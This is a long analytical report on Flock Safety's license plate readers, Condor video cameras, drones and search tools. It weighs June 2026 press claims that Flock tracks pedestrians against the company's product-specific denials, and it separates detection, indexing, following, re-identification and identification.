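# Flock Safety's cameras and pedestrians: what they detect, store and search, and the company's claim not to track people

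## Flock's cameras, its search software and the terms of the dispute

Flock Safety is an Atlanta company that sells cameras, drones and search software to police departments and private customers across the United States. Its best-known product is the automated license plate reader (ALPR or LPR), a roadside camera that photographs passing vehicles and turns their plates and visible features into searchable records. Flock also sells video cameras, and its software can search their footage for a person by description. In June 2026, BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* and articles in other outlets reported that Flock's systems capture pedestrians and make them searchable. The company says it does not track people. Whether this contradicts the reports depends on which products each is describing and on what "track" means.

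### The company and its buyers

Garrett Langley, an electrical engineer in the Atlanta area, founded Flock in 2017 with two former colleagues, Matt Feury and Paige Todd, after a string of break-ins made him ask why the local police had so little evidence. According to *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026), the founders needed only three weeks to put together a working camera in Langley's kitchen. Flock sold first to homeowners' associations, which still made up more than 40% of the business four years later, but police contracts have since overtaken them.

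Gioino puts the network in more than 5,000 communities in 49 states. BGR puts the figure at more than 12,000 communities but gives no basis for it. Flock has more than 5,000 police customers alone, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?*, so private buyers may explain the gap. The site menu on Flock Safety's December 2026 post, *An Important Update on Our Team*, lists apartment buildings, places of worship, grocers, hospitals, banks and hotels, along with public buyers such as police, prisons, schools and parks. A business that owns Flock cameras can choose to share them with the police, so an officer may be able to search footage from cameras the city never bought.

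Investors valued Flock at $8.4 billion in April 2026. Some cities have since cancelled contracts, partly because police officers misused the plate readers. In December the company cut 28% of its staff, after voluntary departures had reduced staff by 18% in October (Primack, 2026, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*). ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reports that 391 jobs were lost and that drones are the fastest-growing product line. Flock had already told Gioino that over half of its new revenue came from products other than plate readers. This matters for pedestrians because the newer products include the ones that film people.

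### How many cameras there are

Most published counts of Flock's cameras measure something slightly different from the company's own total. In August 2026 Flock told Axios that it had over 120,000 cameras (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the same number but specifies plate readers. Two months earlier, Miller's *Flock Cameras Track More Than Your License Plate, And They're Spreading Fast* (2026) gave a figure of more than 100,000, which covers plate readers of every make. Within a day, The Next Web's *Flock’s surveillance cameras are spreading fast across the US* (2026) opened by applying that figure to Flock cameras alone, and only further down credited Engadget, Miller's outlet, with the narrower claim that Flock makes the vast majority of them.

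DeFlock, a crowdsourced map run by the Colorado activist Will Freeman, listed more than 76,000 plate readers in February 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). By August 20 it listed 133,607, of which SlashGear attributes about 82%, or some 110,000, to Flock. Most of that growth probably came from volunteers mapping cameras that were already installed, since Flock's own records suggest that more than 120,000 of its readers were in service in December 2025.

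Those records became public through Joshua Michael, a security researcher. He reported finding an access token on Flock's servers that required no login, and he downloaded the company's device list in December 2025. In September 2026 he published a map based on the list. *Flock Wants The Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline* (Mazurov, 2026) reported that the map showed more than 170,000 cameras and more than 130,000 other devices, well above what Flock had told the press. Mazurov also visited six mapped locations in Arizona and found a Flock camera at each.

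DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras, then corrected the total downward in *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026). It sorted the same records by status and found that the larger counts include devices that Flock had only planned or had already taken down. Of 183,858 entries for plate readers, 41,281 were planned and 18,939 had been removed, which leaves 123,638 in service. The lower figure is more credible because the site had reason to prefer the higher one, although the records are about eight months older than the company's statement to Axios.

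The same list has 13,231 devices in service under the name Condor, Flock's line of video cameras, or roughly one for every nine plate readers. The company's round total appears to leave out the Condors. That would fit the definition in Flock Safety's *What Do Flock Cameras Actually Capture?* (2026), which defines a "Flock camera" as a license plate reader. Most people who see a Flock video camera on a pole would presumably call it a Flock camera too.

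### What each product does

Jalopnik's *How Do Flock Cameras Work?*, citing Flock, reports that a passing vehicle's motion triggers the plate reader, which captures six to 12 frames. Software reads the plate and describes the vehicle by its make, color, damage, stickers and roof racks. Police can use this description, which Flock calls a Vehicle Fingerprint or Vehicle Signature, to search for a car without knowing its plate number. After a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025, investigators had little more than a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates. Providence police searched the records of more than 70 Flock cameras, Gioino writes, and found that the car had passed 14 times since the start of the month. The images showed the plate number, which led police to a rental company.

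Such a search can go back only as long as the customer keeps the images. Flock's standard retention period was 30 days until August 2026, when the company announced a new default of seven days. Each customer can still choose a different period.

Flock has other products, among them microphones that listen for gunshots, but six matter for the question of pedestrians.

| Product | What it records or brings together | Are people an intended subject? |
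| --- | --- | --- |
| Plate readers | Still images of passing vehicles, with plate, vehicle features, time and place | No, by Flock's account |
| Condor video cameras | Live and recorded video | Yes; they send alerts for people as well as vehicles |
| Drones | Live video with zoom, night vision and thermal imaging | In practice yes; police send them to 911 calls to see what is happening |
| FreeForm | Records nothing itself; searches images and video from a plain-language description | Yes on video; vehicles only on plate reader images |
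| FlockOS | Records nothing itself; puts cameras, drones and dispatch data on one screen | Anyone who appears in the connected feeds |
| Nova | Has no camera; links police files, jail data, public records and plate reader data | Yes; users can search by name or phone number |

Press coverage most often misses the difference between the first two rows, plate readers and Condor cameras. Flock Safety says that its plate readers record vehicle sightings and that customers cannot get a live video feed from them. Condor cameras do provide live video. Flock Safety's *Video Cameras* offers them in fixed versions and in versions that an operator can pan, tilt and zoom remotely, and suggests them for parks, parking lots and intersections. The company also sells the ability to detect people. Flock Safety's *New AI Video Analytics Features* (2024) advertises Guardian Mode, which finds people and vehicles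 and zooms in on them without an operator.

FreeForm works with both plate readers and video cameras. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* gives the sample searches "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and "dark SUV with rear bumper damage". The search for the man returns results only from video feeds, while the search for the SUV also returns results from plate readers. When Flock Safety launched the feature in 2025, it said in a footnote that users cannot search for people's characteristics on plate reader feeds. The footnote does not establish whether plate readers photograph pedestrians who happen to be in the frame, or whether the readers' software detects them. FreeForm also accepts video from other manufacturers' cameras, so its searches are not limited to footage from Flock's Condors.

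Flock Safety's *First Eyes on Scene for Safer Outcomes* describes docked drones with cameras that fly to the location of a 911 call, a gunshot alert or a plate reader hit. A police lieutenant in Dunwoody, Georgia, told DroneLife (2025) that an analyst can see a plate reader alert, dispatch a drone within seconds and follow the suspect's vehicle in real time from the same software.

FlockOS makes that possible. Flock Safety sells it as a single screen for plate readers, public and private video, drones and the dispatch system. Berkeley, California, already had the plate readers when proposals for 16 Condor cameras, voluntary feeds from private cameras, and drones came before its council in March 2026. The city's Police Accountability Board objected that all four would then run on one platform under one company (Berkeley PAB, 2026).

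Nova lets police search more than what the cameras record. According to Flock Safety's *One Platform. One Picture. One Clear Mission* (2025), an officer types a name, a phone number or a plate, and the software shows connected people, vehicles, addresses and earlier incidents. It is unclear how widely police use Nova. Flock Safety's *The Future of Public Safety Technology is Almost Here* invites agencies to join a waitlist for it, and the product menu on the company's website in December 2026 does not list it.

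### Six things that "track" can mean

Suppose a woman in a yellow raincoat walks past a video camera at a park gate at 8:05 a.m. and another outside a pharmacy at 8:12. This hypothetical example may combine functions from more than one Flock product.

At the gate, software registers that a person is in the picture. This step, called *detection*, doesn't identify the person, and the system can do it without keeping anything afterward. A camera that sounds an alert when somebody enters a closed parking lot needs only detection.

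*Indexing* happens when the system stores what it detected in a form that a later search can find: a person, this camera, 8:05, and some machine-readable description of how she looked. Ordinary recorded video also shows her, but someone would have to watch it to find her, and indexing removes most of that work.

The next day an officer types "person in yellow raincoat" and gets the clips from the gate and the pharmacy, probably along with clips of a few other people in yellow. This is *searching*, or a people search when the words describe a person. The officer can also set up the search in advance as a watch list, which sends an alert whenever new footage appears to match.

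*Following* means one camera keeping a person in view. The camera at the gate turns and zooms to follow her, controlled by either an operator or software. It stops when she walks out of range, and the pharmacy camera is not involved.

To connect the two sightings, a person or a program has to conclude that the woman seen at 8:12 is the woman seen at 8:05. This kind of match, by appearance across cameras or times, is called *re-identification*. It doesn't require her name, but it does produce a short route, from the park to the pharmacy in seven minutes, even if neither camera moved.

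*Identification* attaches a name or an identity record to a pedestrian. One way to do this is face recognition, which Flock says it does not use. An officer might also know her by sight, or she might get into a car whose plate leads to a registered owner.

A system can do some of these things without doing the others. A camera can follow a woman down the street without storing anything, and the police can learn her name from a single image without knowing where she went next. So a company could truthfully say that its cameras do not identify people while selling a product that detects, indexes and searches for them, and a critic could also be right to call that product a way of tracking people.

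An officer may also re-identify a person from the software's search results. If FreeForm returns two clips and the officer decides that they show the same woman, Flock can fairly say that its software never matched her, but the police still learn her route.

A reporter for 404 Media did something close to this walk, described in *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet*. After researchers discovered that live feeds from some Condor cameras were open to anyone online, the reporter drove to Bakersfield, California, and walked in front of two of them while watching the livestream. The reporter already knew who was on screen, and so supplied both the match between cameras and the name. The walk is therefore good evidence of what the cameras could show a stranger, but not that Flock's software can re-identify or identify anyone.

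"Does Flock track people?" is therefore too broad a question to have one answer. It is more useful to ask, for each product, which of the six acts it performs and which of them the company denies.

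## The June 2026 reports and the evidence behind them

Much of what the press wrote about Flock and pedestrians in June 2026 is based on one television investigation and Flock's own marketing. Several articles that look like independent confirmation repeat the same few quotations, and some writers used evidence about one Flock product to support a claim about another.

### Where the two articles came from

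BGR published its article, by Alec Hively, on the evening of June 15, 2026. It is a short overview of everything Flock collects, covering pedestrians alongside vehicle profiles, gunshot audio and drones. Hively credits Flock with being more candid than its competitors about the data it gathers, though he also calls the company a "surveillance empire". He writes that Flock's cameras and plate readers capture drivers and pedestrians, and that FreeForm, Flock's plain-language search tool, can search a national network for pedestrians who match a description. He also notes that Flock markets "people detection" software to police and private customers.

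ZeroHedge, a financial blog whose contributors share the pen name Tyler Durden, followed on June 16 with *Utterly Flocked* (Durden, 2026). The headline accuses Flock of deploying a nationwide network of cameras that track pedestrians without a warrant. Most of the text retells an investigation by Atlanta News First, a television newsroom in Flock's home city, and InvestigateTV, a national program with the same owner. Durden credits the newsroom and adds some commentary on the Fourth Amendment, but offers no interview or document that is clearly the blog's own, so the post does not independently confirm anything in the broadcast.

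Dwyer (2026) also retold the broadcast, in *Flock Safety's Claim That It Doesn't Track People Faces Mounting Questions* on a personal blog, as did the car website Guessing Headlights in *Investigators Say Flock's Own Training Videos Contradict Its Claim*. Like Durden's account, these add no independent evidence. But where they agree with each other and differ from Durden on a detail, Durden probably changed it.

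### The Atlanta News First investigation

Brendan Keefe's investigation, *Flock Safety claims cameras don't track people*, was the second report in a series about Flock. It compared the company's denial with its training videos and with what its newest cameras can do. Keefe also interviewed Flock's chief communications officer, Josh Thomas, and two of the company's best-known critics.

Dwyer recounts three passages from the training videos, which are webinars in which Flock teaches police officers to use its products. In one, trainers talk about tracking vehicles "from location to location to location". In another presentation, officers are told that they can "track your suspect's movements". In the third passage, an officer describes how investigators used Flock cameras to follow a suspect into Kentucky.

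The first of these became the best-known line of the investigation, and its meaning shifted as people repeated it. The instructor was talking about a vehicle, but KWQC, a sister station in Iowa, ran the report as *Flock says its cameras don't track people. Its training videos say otherwise* (2026) and introduced it by saying that the videos show police tracking suspects "from location to location to location". Durden's ZeroHedge article is more accurate on this point because it quotes a longer version of the sentence, which includes the words "that vehicle".

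The difference matters because a plate reader can connect two sightings of a car by its plate, which a pedestrian doesn't have. An officer who follows a car from camera to camera may well be following the person inside it, so the quotation undercuts a blanket claim that Flock's products never track anybody. But it doesn't support the idea that police can do the same with someone on foot. The Kentucky story has the same limit, since a suspect who crosses a state line most likely drove. The remark about a "suspect's movements" could refer to travel by car or on foot, and none of the retellings gives enough context to tell which.

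According to Dwyer, Flock's training videos describe how Guardian Mode, the setting in which a Condor camera finds people by itself, can "acquire and track" them as they walk. If the quotation is accurate, Flock's own trainers used the word "track" for pedestrians, which would embarrass the company more than anything said about a vehicle. The word would still refer to one camera keeping a person in view. Dwyer is also the only source for the phrase. Durden leaves it out, which is surprising because Durden was looking for exactly this kind of contradiction.

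Evidence from a different webinar comes closer to showing police tracking a person across many cameras. In *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters*, a later 404 Media report, Ross Bourgeois, who runs the real-time crime center in New Orleans, describes the city's response after a man killed 14 people on Bourbon Street on January 1, 2025. He says police used a very large number of cameras in a short time to recreate the attacker's movements, and he mentions both the city's cameras and its plate readers. However, police did this after the crime, and Bourgeois was speaking of the city's whole network, which may include cameras from other manufacturers.

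Keefe's team also tested a Condor on a trail in Georgia. According to Guessing Headlights, the camera kept following the reporter when he changed direction. This is the investigation's most direct evidence about pedestrians. It shows that one camera followed one man, but not that the camera made him searchable afterward or that a second camera could have picked him up when he left the first one's view.

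Most of the rest came from critics. Benn Jordan, a YouTuber and security researcher, told Keefe that Flock's cameras use AI to "zoom in and follow you around", even if the police have no reason to be interested in you. He had earlier discovered the open Condor feeds, and he described watching a woman jog alone on a wooded trail. He also argued that 30 days of plate reader records, plotted on a map, amount to having had a GPS unit on your car for a month. This comparison is about cars rather than pedestrians, and it somewhat overstates what the cameras record, because a GPS unit logs a position continuously and a plate reader only records a car that passes it.

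Will Freeman of DeFlock showed Keefe a route planner that avoids the cameras. A drive that normally takes five minutes took 14, which gives some indication of how densely plate readers cover one Colorado city. The demonstration did not involve cameras that detect people, so it doesn't show what a pedestrian on the same streets would encounter.

### Thomas's replies

Thomas disputed the word "tracking" with two separate arguments, one for each kind of camera.

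Thomas argued that plate readers capture separate points in time and do not monitor anyone continuously. *Flock Tracks You* (2026), published in April by the surveillance trade publication IPVM, quotes an earlier video on Flock's website in which he calls it a misconception that Flock tracks people wherever they go. He says in the video that each plate read is "a single point in time from a single location". IPVM argued that the next video on the same page undercut his claim. The charge that Flock's executives contradict the company's denial therefore predates Keefe's report by two months.

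Thomas was describing how the camera collects data, and his argument is correct about any single record. But the instructor in the webinar was explaining what an officer can do with several records.

Accounts differ on what Thomas said about the Condors. Durden reports that he attributed Guardian Mode to object detection, as opposed to persistent tracking. Guessing Headlights reports more loosely that Flock did not want the feature described as tracking a person's movements "in the broader sense". The camera does have to detect a person before it can turn toward one, but object detection doesn't fully describe the Georgia test, because a camera that only detected the reporter would not have needed to move. The looser version is easier to defend, since the camera stopped following him once he was out of view and no account of the test mentions any record of where he went next.

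Thomas answered the other criticisms more briefly. He blamed the open video feeds on Verizon, which he said had supplied SIM cards with public internet addresses. Verizon did not comment. He responded to criticism about officers misusing the system by pointing to the audit logs that record each search. He also said that Flock helps solve about 700,000 crimes a year. None of the retellings explains how the company got that number, and it has no bearing on whether the cameras track pedestrians.

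### The main claims compared

The table lists the main claims in the BGR and ZeroHedge articles. A claim marked "stretched" goes further than its evidence, though it may still turn out to be true.

| Claim | Evidence behind it | Product the evidence concerns | Stretched? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flock's cameras and plate readers capture drivers and pedestrians (BGR) | Flock's marketing of people detection | Video cameras | No for video cameras; yes for plate readers |
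| FreeForm searches a national network for pedestrians (BGR) | FreeForm does accept descriptions of people | FreeForm, on video only by Flock's account | Yes, in scale |
| Flock runs a nationwide pedestrian-tracking network (Durden) | Guardian Mode, the Georgia test and a count of mapped cameras | Condor for the first two; plate readers for the count | Yes |
| Flock's webinars contradict its denial (Durden) | Three remarks about vehicles and suspects | Mostly plate readers | Yes, if applied to pedestrians |
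| Police can reconstruct months of any vehicle's travel (Durden) | Searches that go back up to 30 days | Plate readers | Yes |
| Over 70 Condor cameras streamed openly online (Durden) | Jordan's discovery | Condor | Slightly |
| Officers have used Flock to stalk former partners (Durden) | Arrests in several places | Probably plate reader searches | Slightly |
| More than two dozen cities have canceled contracts (Durden) | Cancellations and reviews | Contracts, whatever they covered | Probably |

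### What ZeroHedge did with the camera count

Durden reports that DeFlock has mapped over 88,000 Flock cameras, and in the next paragraph describes AI features that zoom in on individuals and follow them. Durden doesn't explicitly say that all 88,000 cameras have these features, but a reader who has just seen a headline about a nationwide network of pedestrian-tracking cameras will naturally take the number as the size of that network.

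The number is wrong for that purpose in two ways. First, it includes cameras that aren't Flock's. OPB's public television segment *Under Surveillance* makes this distinction when it cites crowdsourced counts. If Flock's share in June was 82%, the figure SlashGear gave for August, about 72,000 of the 88,000 cameras were Flock's.

A more serious problem is that DeFlock maps plate readers, while the feature that follows people belongs to the Condors. Flock's December 2025 device list shows 13,231 Condors in service, about 15% of ZeroHedge's figure of roughly 88,000. Fewer than that can turn to follow someone, because some Condors are fixed. Flock may have installed more since then, but it would have needed several times as many to come close to ZeroHedge's figure.

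Part of the headline is still accurate. Condors are in use in many parts of the country, so "nationwide" is fair. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* describes them as cameras designed to record and track people, so "pedestrian-tracking" is defensible if it means that a camera can keep a pedestrian in view. "Network" lacks support because it suggests that the cameras work together to track someone, and no account of the investigation describes one Condor recognizing a pedestrian whom another had seen.

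The word "warrantless" also comes from a description of plate readers. Dwyer writes that investigators can search the records of passing vehicles without a warrant, and Durden's headline applies the word to the pedestrian cameras. Investigators may well be able to search that footage without a warrant too, but the retellings don't discuss it.

### Smaller changes in the retelling

Several other details became more dramatic in the ZeroHedge version. Durden first writes that police can reconstruct "months" of travel history, but gives the limit as 30 days in the next paragraph. Both other retellings also say 30 days, as does the title of the newsroom's podcast episode, Atlanta News First's *Flock cameras track everyone for 30 days* (2026). Police could search months of images if a customer chose to keep them longer, but no retelling mentions such a customer.

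404 Media originally reported that the video feeds of at least 60 Condor cameras were exposed, and Thomas put the number at 60 to 70. Durden's figure of "over 70" differs slightly, but the claim is otherwise sound. Flock Safety's *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025) acknowledged the problem without giving a number and stated that it affected no plate readers.

Durden also writes that officers have been arrested for using Flock cameras to stalk former partners. Dwyer qualifies the same claim with "allegedly", and the Atlanta News First podcast page refers to alleged misuse. Guessing Headlights describes officers accused of using databases to monitor people, which suggests that they looked up plates rather than watching anyone through a camera. The allegation is serious whichever product they used, but it is not an example of a camera following a pedestrian.

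Durden reports more than two dozen cancellations by cities, while Dwyer says more than two dozen municipalities have begun "reconsidering" their relationship with Flock and that Denver is among those that canceled. Guessing Headlights supports Dwyer's account, since it describes a mixture of reviews and cancellations.

Durden also repeats Jordan's suggestion that the pedestrian-tracking hardware appeared conveniently soon after Flock had insisted that it only photographed license plates. The retellings don't include a date for that statement, so the timing is hard to check. But the feature was already public by June 2026, since Flock first published its post on Guardian Mode in August 2024. The company revised the post on June 26, 2026, 11 days after Keefe's report, so the current wording may not be what Flock told customers in 2024.

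### What BGR got right and wrong

BGR claims that Flock's "cameras and ALPRs" capture pedestrians. This is easier to support for the video cameras, which Flock advertises as able to detect people, than for the plate readers. Flock sells people detection with its video products, so its marketing of that feature doesn't show that the plate readers capture pedestrians too.

BGR could also have cited Jordan's interview with PCMag, excerpted in TagTeam's *Creepy Reality Behind the License Plate Cameras in Your Town*. Jordan said that Flock's plate readers can recognize people and that he had found pictures of himself in the footage. He is a firsthand witness, but he had also viewed Condor video, and the quotation doesn't make clear which kind of camera took the pictures. BGR does mention that the plate readers catalog bicycles as well as cars. A picture of a moving bicycle will nearly always have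 a person in it, so the claim is plausible on this point at least. The claim about "drivers" is less certain, because Flock Safety states in a fact sheet headed "Myths & Facts" that its plate readers photograph the rear of vehicles, and a driver's face would seldom be visible from that angle.

The claim about FreeForm is broadly true. According to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, police have used the tool at least hundreds of times to look for particular people, with searches such as "person on skateboard". BGR overstates the national network's role. 404 Media found that searches for people were typically smaller than the nationwide searches for vehicles. This fits Flock's statement that searching for a description of a person returns results only from video. If that is right, these searches cannot reach the roughly 120,000 plate readers that make up most of the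 national network.

BGR also applies Flock's denial about plate readers to FreeForm's searches by description. Flock tends to word its denials for a specific product. In the fact sheet, for instance, it answers the accusation of tracking people everywhere with a sentence about plate readers and vehicles, and promises nothing about video. Extending such a denial to FreeForm leads readers to think Flock promised more than it did. Any record of a police search for a man in a particular shirt would then seem to prove that Flock had lied, even though Flock openly advertises that kind of search.

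ZeroHedge made the reverse mistake and applied facts about plate readers to the video cameras. Miller avoided both mistakes in an article for Engadget later that month, which treated the plate readers and Flock's AI video cameras separately and described only the video cameras as tracking individuals.

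## What Flock says about people, and which products each statement covers

Most of Flock's written denials about people concern its plate readers, but one covers the whole company without any qualifier and conflicts with what Flock says when it sells video search. The scope of each denial depends on which product Flock names, what act it denies, and whether it adds a limiting word such as "continuously".

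### The broadest denial

*Safety Is a Fundamental Right*, a page in Flock Safety's online trust center, where the company answers questions about privacy, states that "Flock cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals." The statement doesn't name a product, and the word "cannot" makes it a claim about what the technology is able to do, not only about what Flock intends.

Flock's claim not to track people comes near the end of an answer about facial recognition. Just before it, Flock says that searches "are based on vehicle characteristics, and not identity", so it may have meant only its plate readers. But the statement about searches is also wrong if it applies to everything Flock sells, because FreeForm searches video for people by their clothing.

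The verbs "recognize" and "track" are also vague. "Recognize" could mean identifying someone or only detecting that a person is in the picture, which Flock's video cameras do. "Track" could mean following a person or re-identifying them, and Flock doesn't specify which.

The page is undated. A Wired article from August 2026, excerpted in Slashdot's *Flock is Secretly Building a Powerful New Prompt-Based AI Tool for Police* (2026), reports that Flock has told the public this "for years", but gives no earlier example. The page appears to have been edited at least once, since Flock Safety has published it both with and without answers about the data analysis company Palantir, but the sentence is identical in both versions.

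In June, KWQC summarized Flock's position as a claim that its cameras don't track people. The trust center sentence is the closest match in Flock's own writing.

### Denials about plate readers

Flock Safety's *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* (2026), a blog post dated both February 26 and March 18, contains the strongest denial about a single product: "Flock ALPRs do not and cannot track vehicles, much less individual people." Flock qualifies the claim elsewhere in the post. In the summary at the top, it says that plate readers cannot track people or vehicles "over time". Two sentences after the denial, it says they cannot track "the whole of anyone's movements", a point it attributes to court rulings.

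These are quite different claims. If police used plate readers to trace a car across a city for an afternoon, most people would call that tracking, even though it would fall far short of capturing all the driver's movements. Flock uses the word this way later in the same post, when it argues that a capability is different from an intention and refers to "a tool that can be used across jurisdictions to track a stolen vehicle". That is inconsistent with the claim that plate readers cannot track vehicles.

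Flock Safety's *Separating Fact From Fiction*, a page saved by Have I Been Flocked, a website critical of the company, gives a milder version of the denial. It answers the same accusation in almost the same words, but says only that plate readers "do not track vehicles in the whole of their movements", which is much easier to defend. The saved copy has a 2026 copyright line but no exact date, so it's unclear whether Flock strengthened or softened the wording.

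Other denials about plate readers concern identity. A separate Flock Safety page with the same title as the trust center page, *Safety Is a Fundamental Right*, says that "Flock ALPR does not identify drivers or passengers" and that ALPR cannot recognize people. BGR took its quotation about faces and identity from similar text. Almost every denial on the page names ALPR, so Flock can limit a statement to one product.

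Flock's most restrained account is *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works* (Lieberman, 2026), published on its blog on July 23. Lieberman writes that Flock's plate readers do not identify drivers or passengers, use facial recognition, record conversations or track phones. She doesn't deny that police can use the readers to track a vehicle.

### When Flock writes "Flock cameras" or just "Flock"

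In *What Do Flock Cameras Actually Capture?*, published on May 22, 2026, Flock Safety says that its cameras are "not designed to search for people, scan faces, or track individuals". Earlier in the post, the company defines a "Flock camera" as a license plate reader, so the denial does not cover the Condors, although it seems to when read on its own.

"Not designed to" is also weaker than "cannot". A plate reader that photographs a passing cyclist has captured a person, even if it wasn't designed to. Jalopnik dismisses the sentence as "a distinction without a difference", since police who find a car have a good chance of finding its owner, but that objection doesn't apply to pedestrians.

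The post is now also dated August 13, the day Flock announced its shorter retention period, according to Axios. It gives the new default of seven days, so Flock must have revised at least that part.

The company's "What Is Flock?" page also gives seven days, which suggests that its current text is from mid-August or later. The page lists several denials under the heading "What Flock LPR does not do", but the entries themselves refer only to "Flock". According to these entries, Flock does not identify people "by their faces", does not identify who is inside a vehicle, and "does not continuously track people or vehicles".

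The last claim would be false without the heading, which is easy to lose when someone quotes an entry. Police in Dunwoody can send a Flock drone to follow a suspect's car in real time, which seems to be continuous tracking. The claim is sound for plate readers alone, because they take a few still images of each passing vehicle and cannot keep watching it.

The qualifiers make these entries more accurate but less reassuring. "By their faces" does not rule out identifying people in other ways, such as looking up a car's registered owner, and "continuously" does not rule out a series of separate sightings.

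| Where the denial appears | Date | Product named | Act denied | Qualifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust center | Undated; Wired quoted it in August 2026 | Flock as a whole | Recognizing, identifying or tracking individuals | None |
| *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* | February and March 2026 | Plate readers | Tracking vehicles or people | None in the main sentence; "over time" in the summary |
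| *Separating Fact From Fiction* | 2026 | Plate readers | Tracking vehicles | "in the whole of their movements" |
| *What Do Flock Cameras Actually Capture?* | May 2026, revised in August | "Flock cameras", defined as plate readers | Searching for people, scanning faces, tracking individuals | "not designed to" |
| Lieberman's blog post | July 2026 | Plate readers | Identifying drivers or passengers | None |
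| "What Is Flock?" | Probably August 2026 or later | "Flock", under a heading about plate readers | Identifying people; tracking people or vehicles | "by their faces"; "continuously" |

### The facial recognition denial

Flock's statements about facial recognition are more consistent than its other statements about people. Its *Privacy and Ethics Factsheet*, an older handout on the website of Westfield, Indiana, says "We do not use facial recognition". The plate reader product page, *Flock LPR*, says of facial recognition, "Not included. Not planned." Another Flock page, *Answering Common Questions About Flock*, says the company's systems in general do not involve facial recognition, predictive policing or demographic profiling.

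Facial recognition means comparing a face with stored faces to work out whose it is. Flock can truthfully deny doing this and still sell cameras that take clear pictures of faces. *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes 404 Media's report that Condor cameras can zoom in on people's faces automatically, which 404 Media attributes to Flock's marketing. A camera also doesn't need facial recognition to detect a pedestrian or keep one in view, so the denial doesn't rebut the June reports.

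Flock makes a broader denial about FreeForm. Flock Safety's *How AI Video Search Helps Healthcare Security Teams Respond Faster* (2026) says that the tool uses neither facial recognition nor "person recognition" and is not designed to identify a specific person. This is one of the few denials that clearly apply to video. It would be important if "person recognition" included matching a pedestrian across cameras by clothing or build, but Flock doesn't define the term.

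Whether Flock's denials about demographics hold also depends on the product. In *Separating Fact From Fiction*, Flock says its plate reader system "cannot be used to search for human characteristics, like race or gender". That can't be true of FreeForm, because Flock's own sample search begins with the word "man". Flock's company-wide promise of no demographic "profiling" is easier to reconcile with such a search, since looking for one man in a blue shirt isn't profiling in the usual sense.

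### What Flock says when it sells video

Flock Safety is much more direct about people on its sales pages. It promises "instant alerts for people and vehicles" from its video cameras and lists People Detection Alerts among the cameras' features. It advertises FreeForm under the heading "Get Alerts When Your Suspect Appears".

Neither of these strictly contradicts the trust center. Flock could reply that its software only detects that somebody is present, or that their clothes fit a description, without recognizing an individual. That is a narrow but possible use of "recognize".

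Flock's July 14, 2026 post for hospitals is harder to read as being only about vehicles. It says FreeForm and connected cameras can help a security team "identify and track a reported threat across the property in real time". "Identify" and "track" are two of the three verbs that Flock uses in the trust center for things it cannot do. The threat could conceivably be a vehicle, since FreeForm searches for those too. But Flock says the aim is to act before the threat reaches a patient or staff member, and one of the post's two sample searches is for a man in a camo hoodie and an orange hat.

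If the threat is a person, the trust center's statement that Flock "cannot" track individuals and the company's advertising cannot both be true in the ordinary meaning of their words. Flock could argue that the security team does the tracking and its software only helps. The trust center's statement would then be true in roughly the sense that no tool can track anyone by itself, but a visitor who reads it would hardly expect Flock to advertise the product for tracking individuals.

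Flock also says in the trust center that searches are based on vehicle characteristics, but in the hospital post it says that "people search is based on observable visual characteristics", such as clothing and accessories. This conflict is even plainer than the other one because it doesn't depend on what "track" means. The trust center statement can be true only of plate reader searches.

### Older promises in city documents

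Flock once made a much stronger promise about pedestrians. Its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a handout for the media, says that the company "does not and will never include facial recognition or footage of passerby or pedestrians". The handout is undated, but it comes from a time when Flock had about 270 employees and served some 1,200 cities, far fewer than now. It describes only one camera, the Falcon, which is a license plate reader.

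Flock has, by its own account, kept the first half of the promise, but it has broken the second. It sells video cameras for parks, with alerts for people, and these capture footage of pedestrians. The promise was out of date by August 2024 at the latest, when Flock first published its post on Guardian Mode. It is harder to excuse as loose wording than the trust center sentence, because "will never" is a commitment about future products.

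Cities have repeated this promise to residents. The website of Bloomington, Illinois, copies Flock Safety's sentence word for word in a passage about plate readers. Residents have no obvious way to know that the sentence comes from an old company handout, or that Flock now sells another kind of camera that it doesn't cover.

The same handout says, more carefully, that Flock's cameras "cannot follow or track vehicles once they leave the camera's view". This describes what a single plate reader can do better than the unqualified "cannot track vehicles" of 2026, because it specifies that the limit is one camera's field of view.

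A Flock Safety flyer in the council papers of Sweeny, Texas, promotes the company's plate readers with the assurance that "Devices only capture vehicle data, not people". But the flyer also shows a sample screen that reads "PERSON DETECTED", with a label for people detection in a parking lot after hours. The alert may have come from another company's video camera rather than a plate reader, since the flyer also advertises the option of connecting such cameras to FlockOS. Even so, a council member would have seen both the assurance and the alert in an advertisement for plate readers.

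Council papers from Bel Aire, Kansas, include a handout titled *What is Flock?*, which says that Flock's plate reader product focuses "solely on vehicles and license plates, not people" and "does not identify individuals". The company's current page of nearly the same name makes the narrower claims that Flock doesn't identify people by their faces or identify who is inside a vehicle. This difference doesn't show whether Flock has changed its claims, because the handout is undated and a phrase like "the Flock company goal" suggests that somebody outside the company wrote or adapted it.

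### If the general statements mean plate readers

The most charitable explanation is that Flock's staff write "Flock" when they mean the plate readers. Several facts support this. Plate readers were the company's original product and still far outnumber the Condors. The sweeping claim in the trust center answer comes immediately after a discussion of vehicle searches, and the "What Is Flock?" page uses the bare company name under a heading about plate readers.

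Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, also talks as if the company made only plate readers. After Los Angeles police let their Flock contract expire, he told a local station that the technology is simple: a car drives by and Flock takes "a static picture". "That's what the technology is," he said. According to 404 Media's *Flock's CEO Says its ALPRs Don't Do Video*, this is wrong even for the plate readers, which Flock has repeatedly announced can do video.

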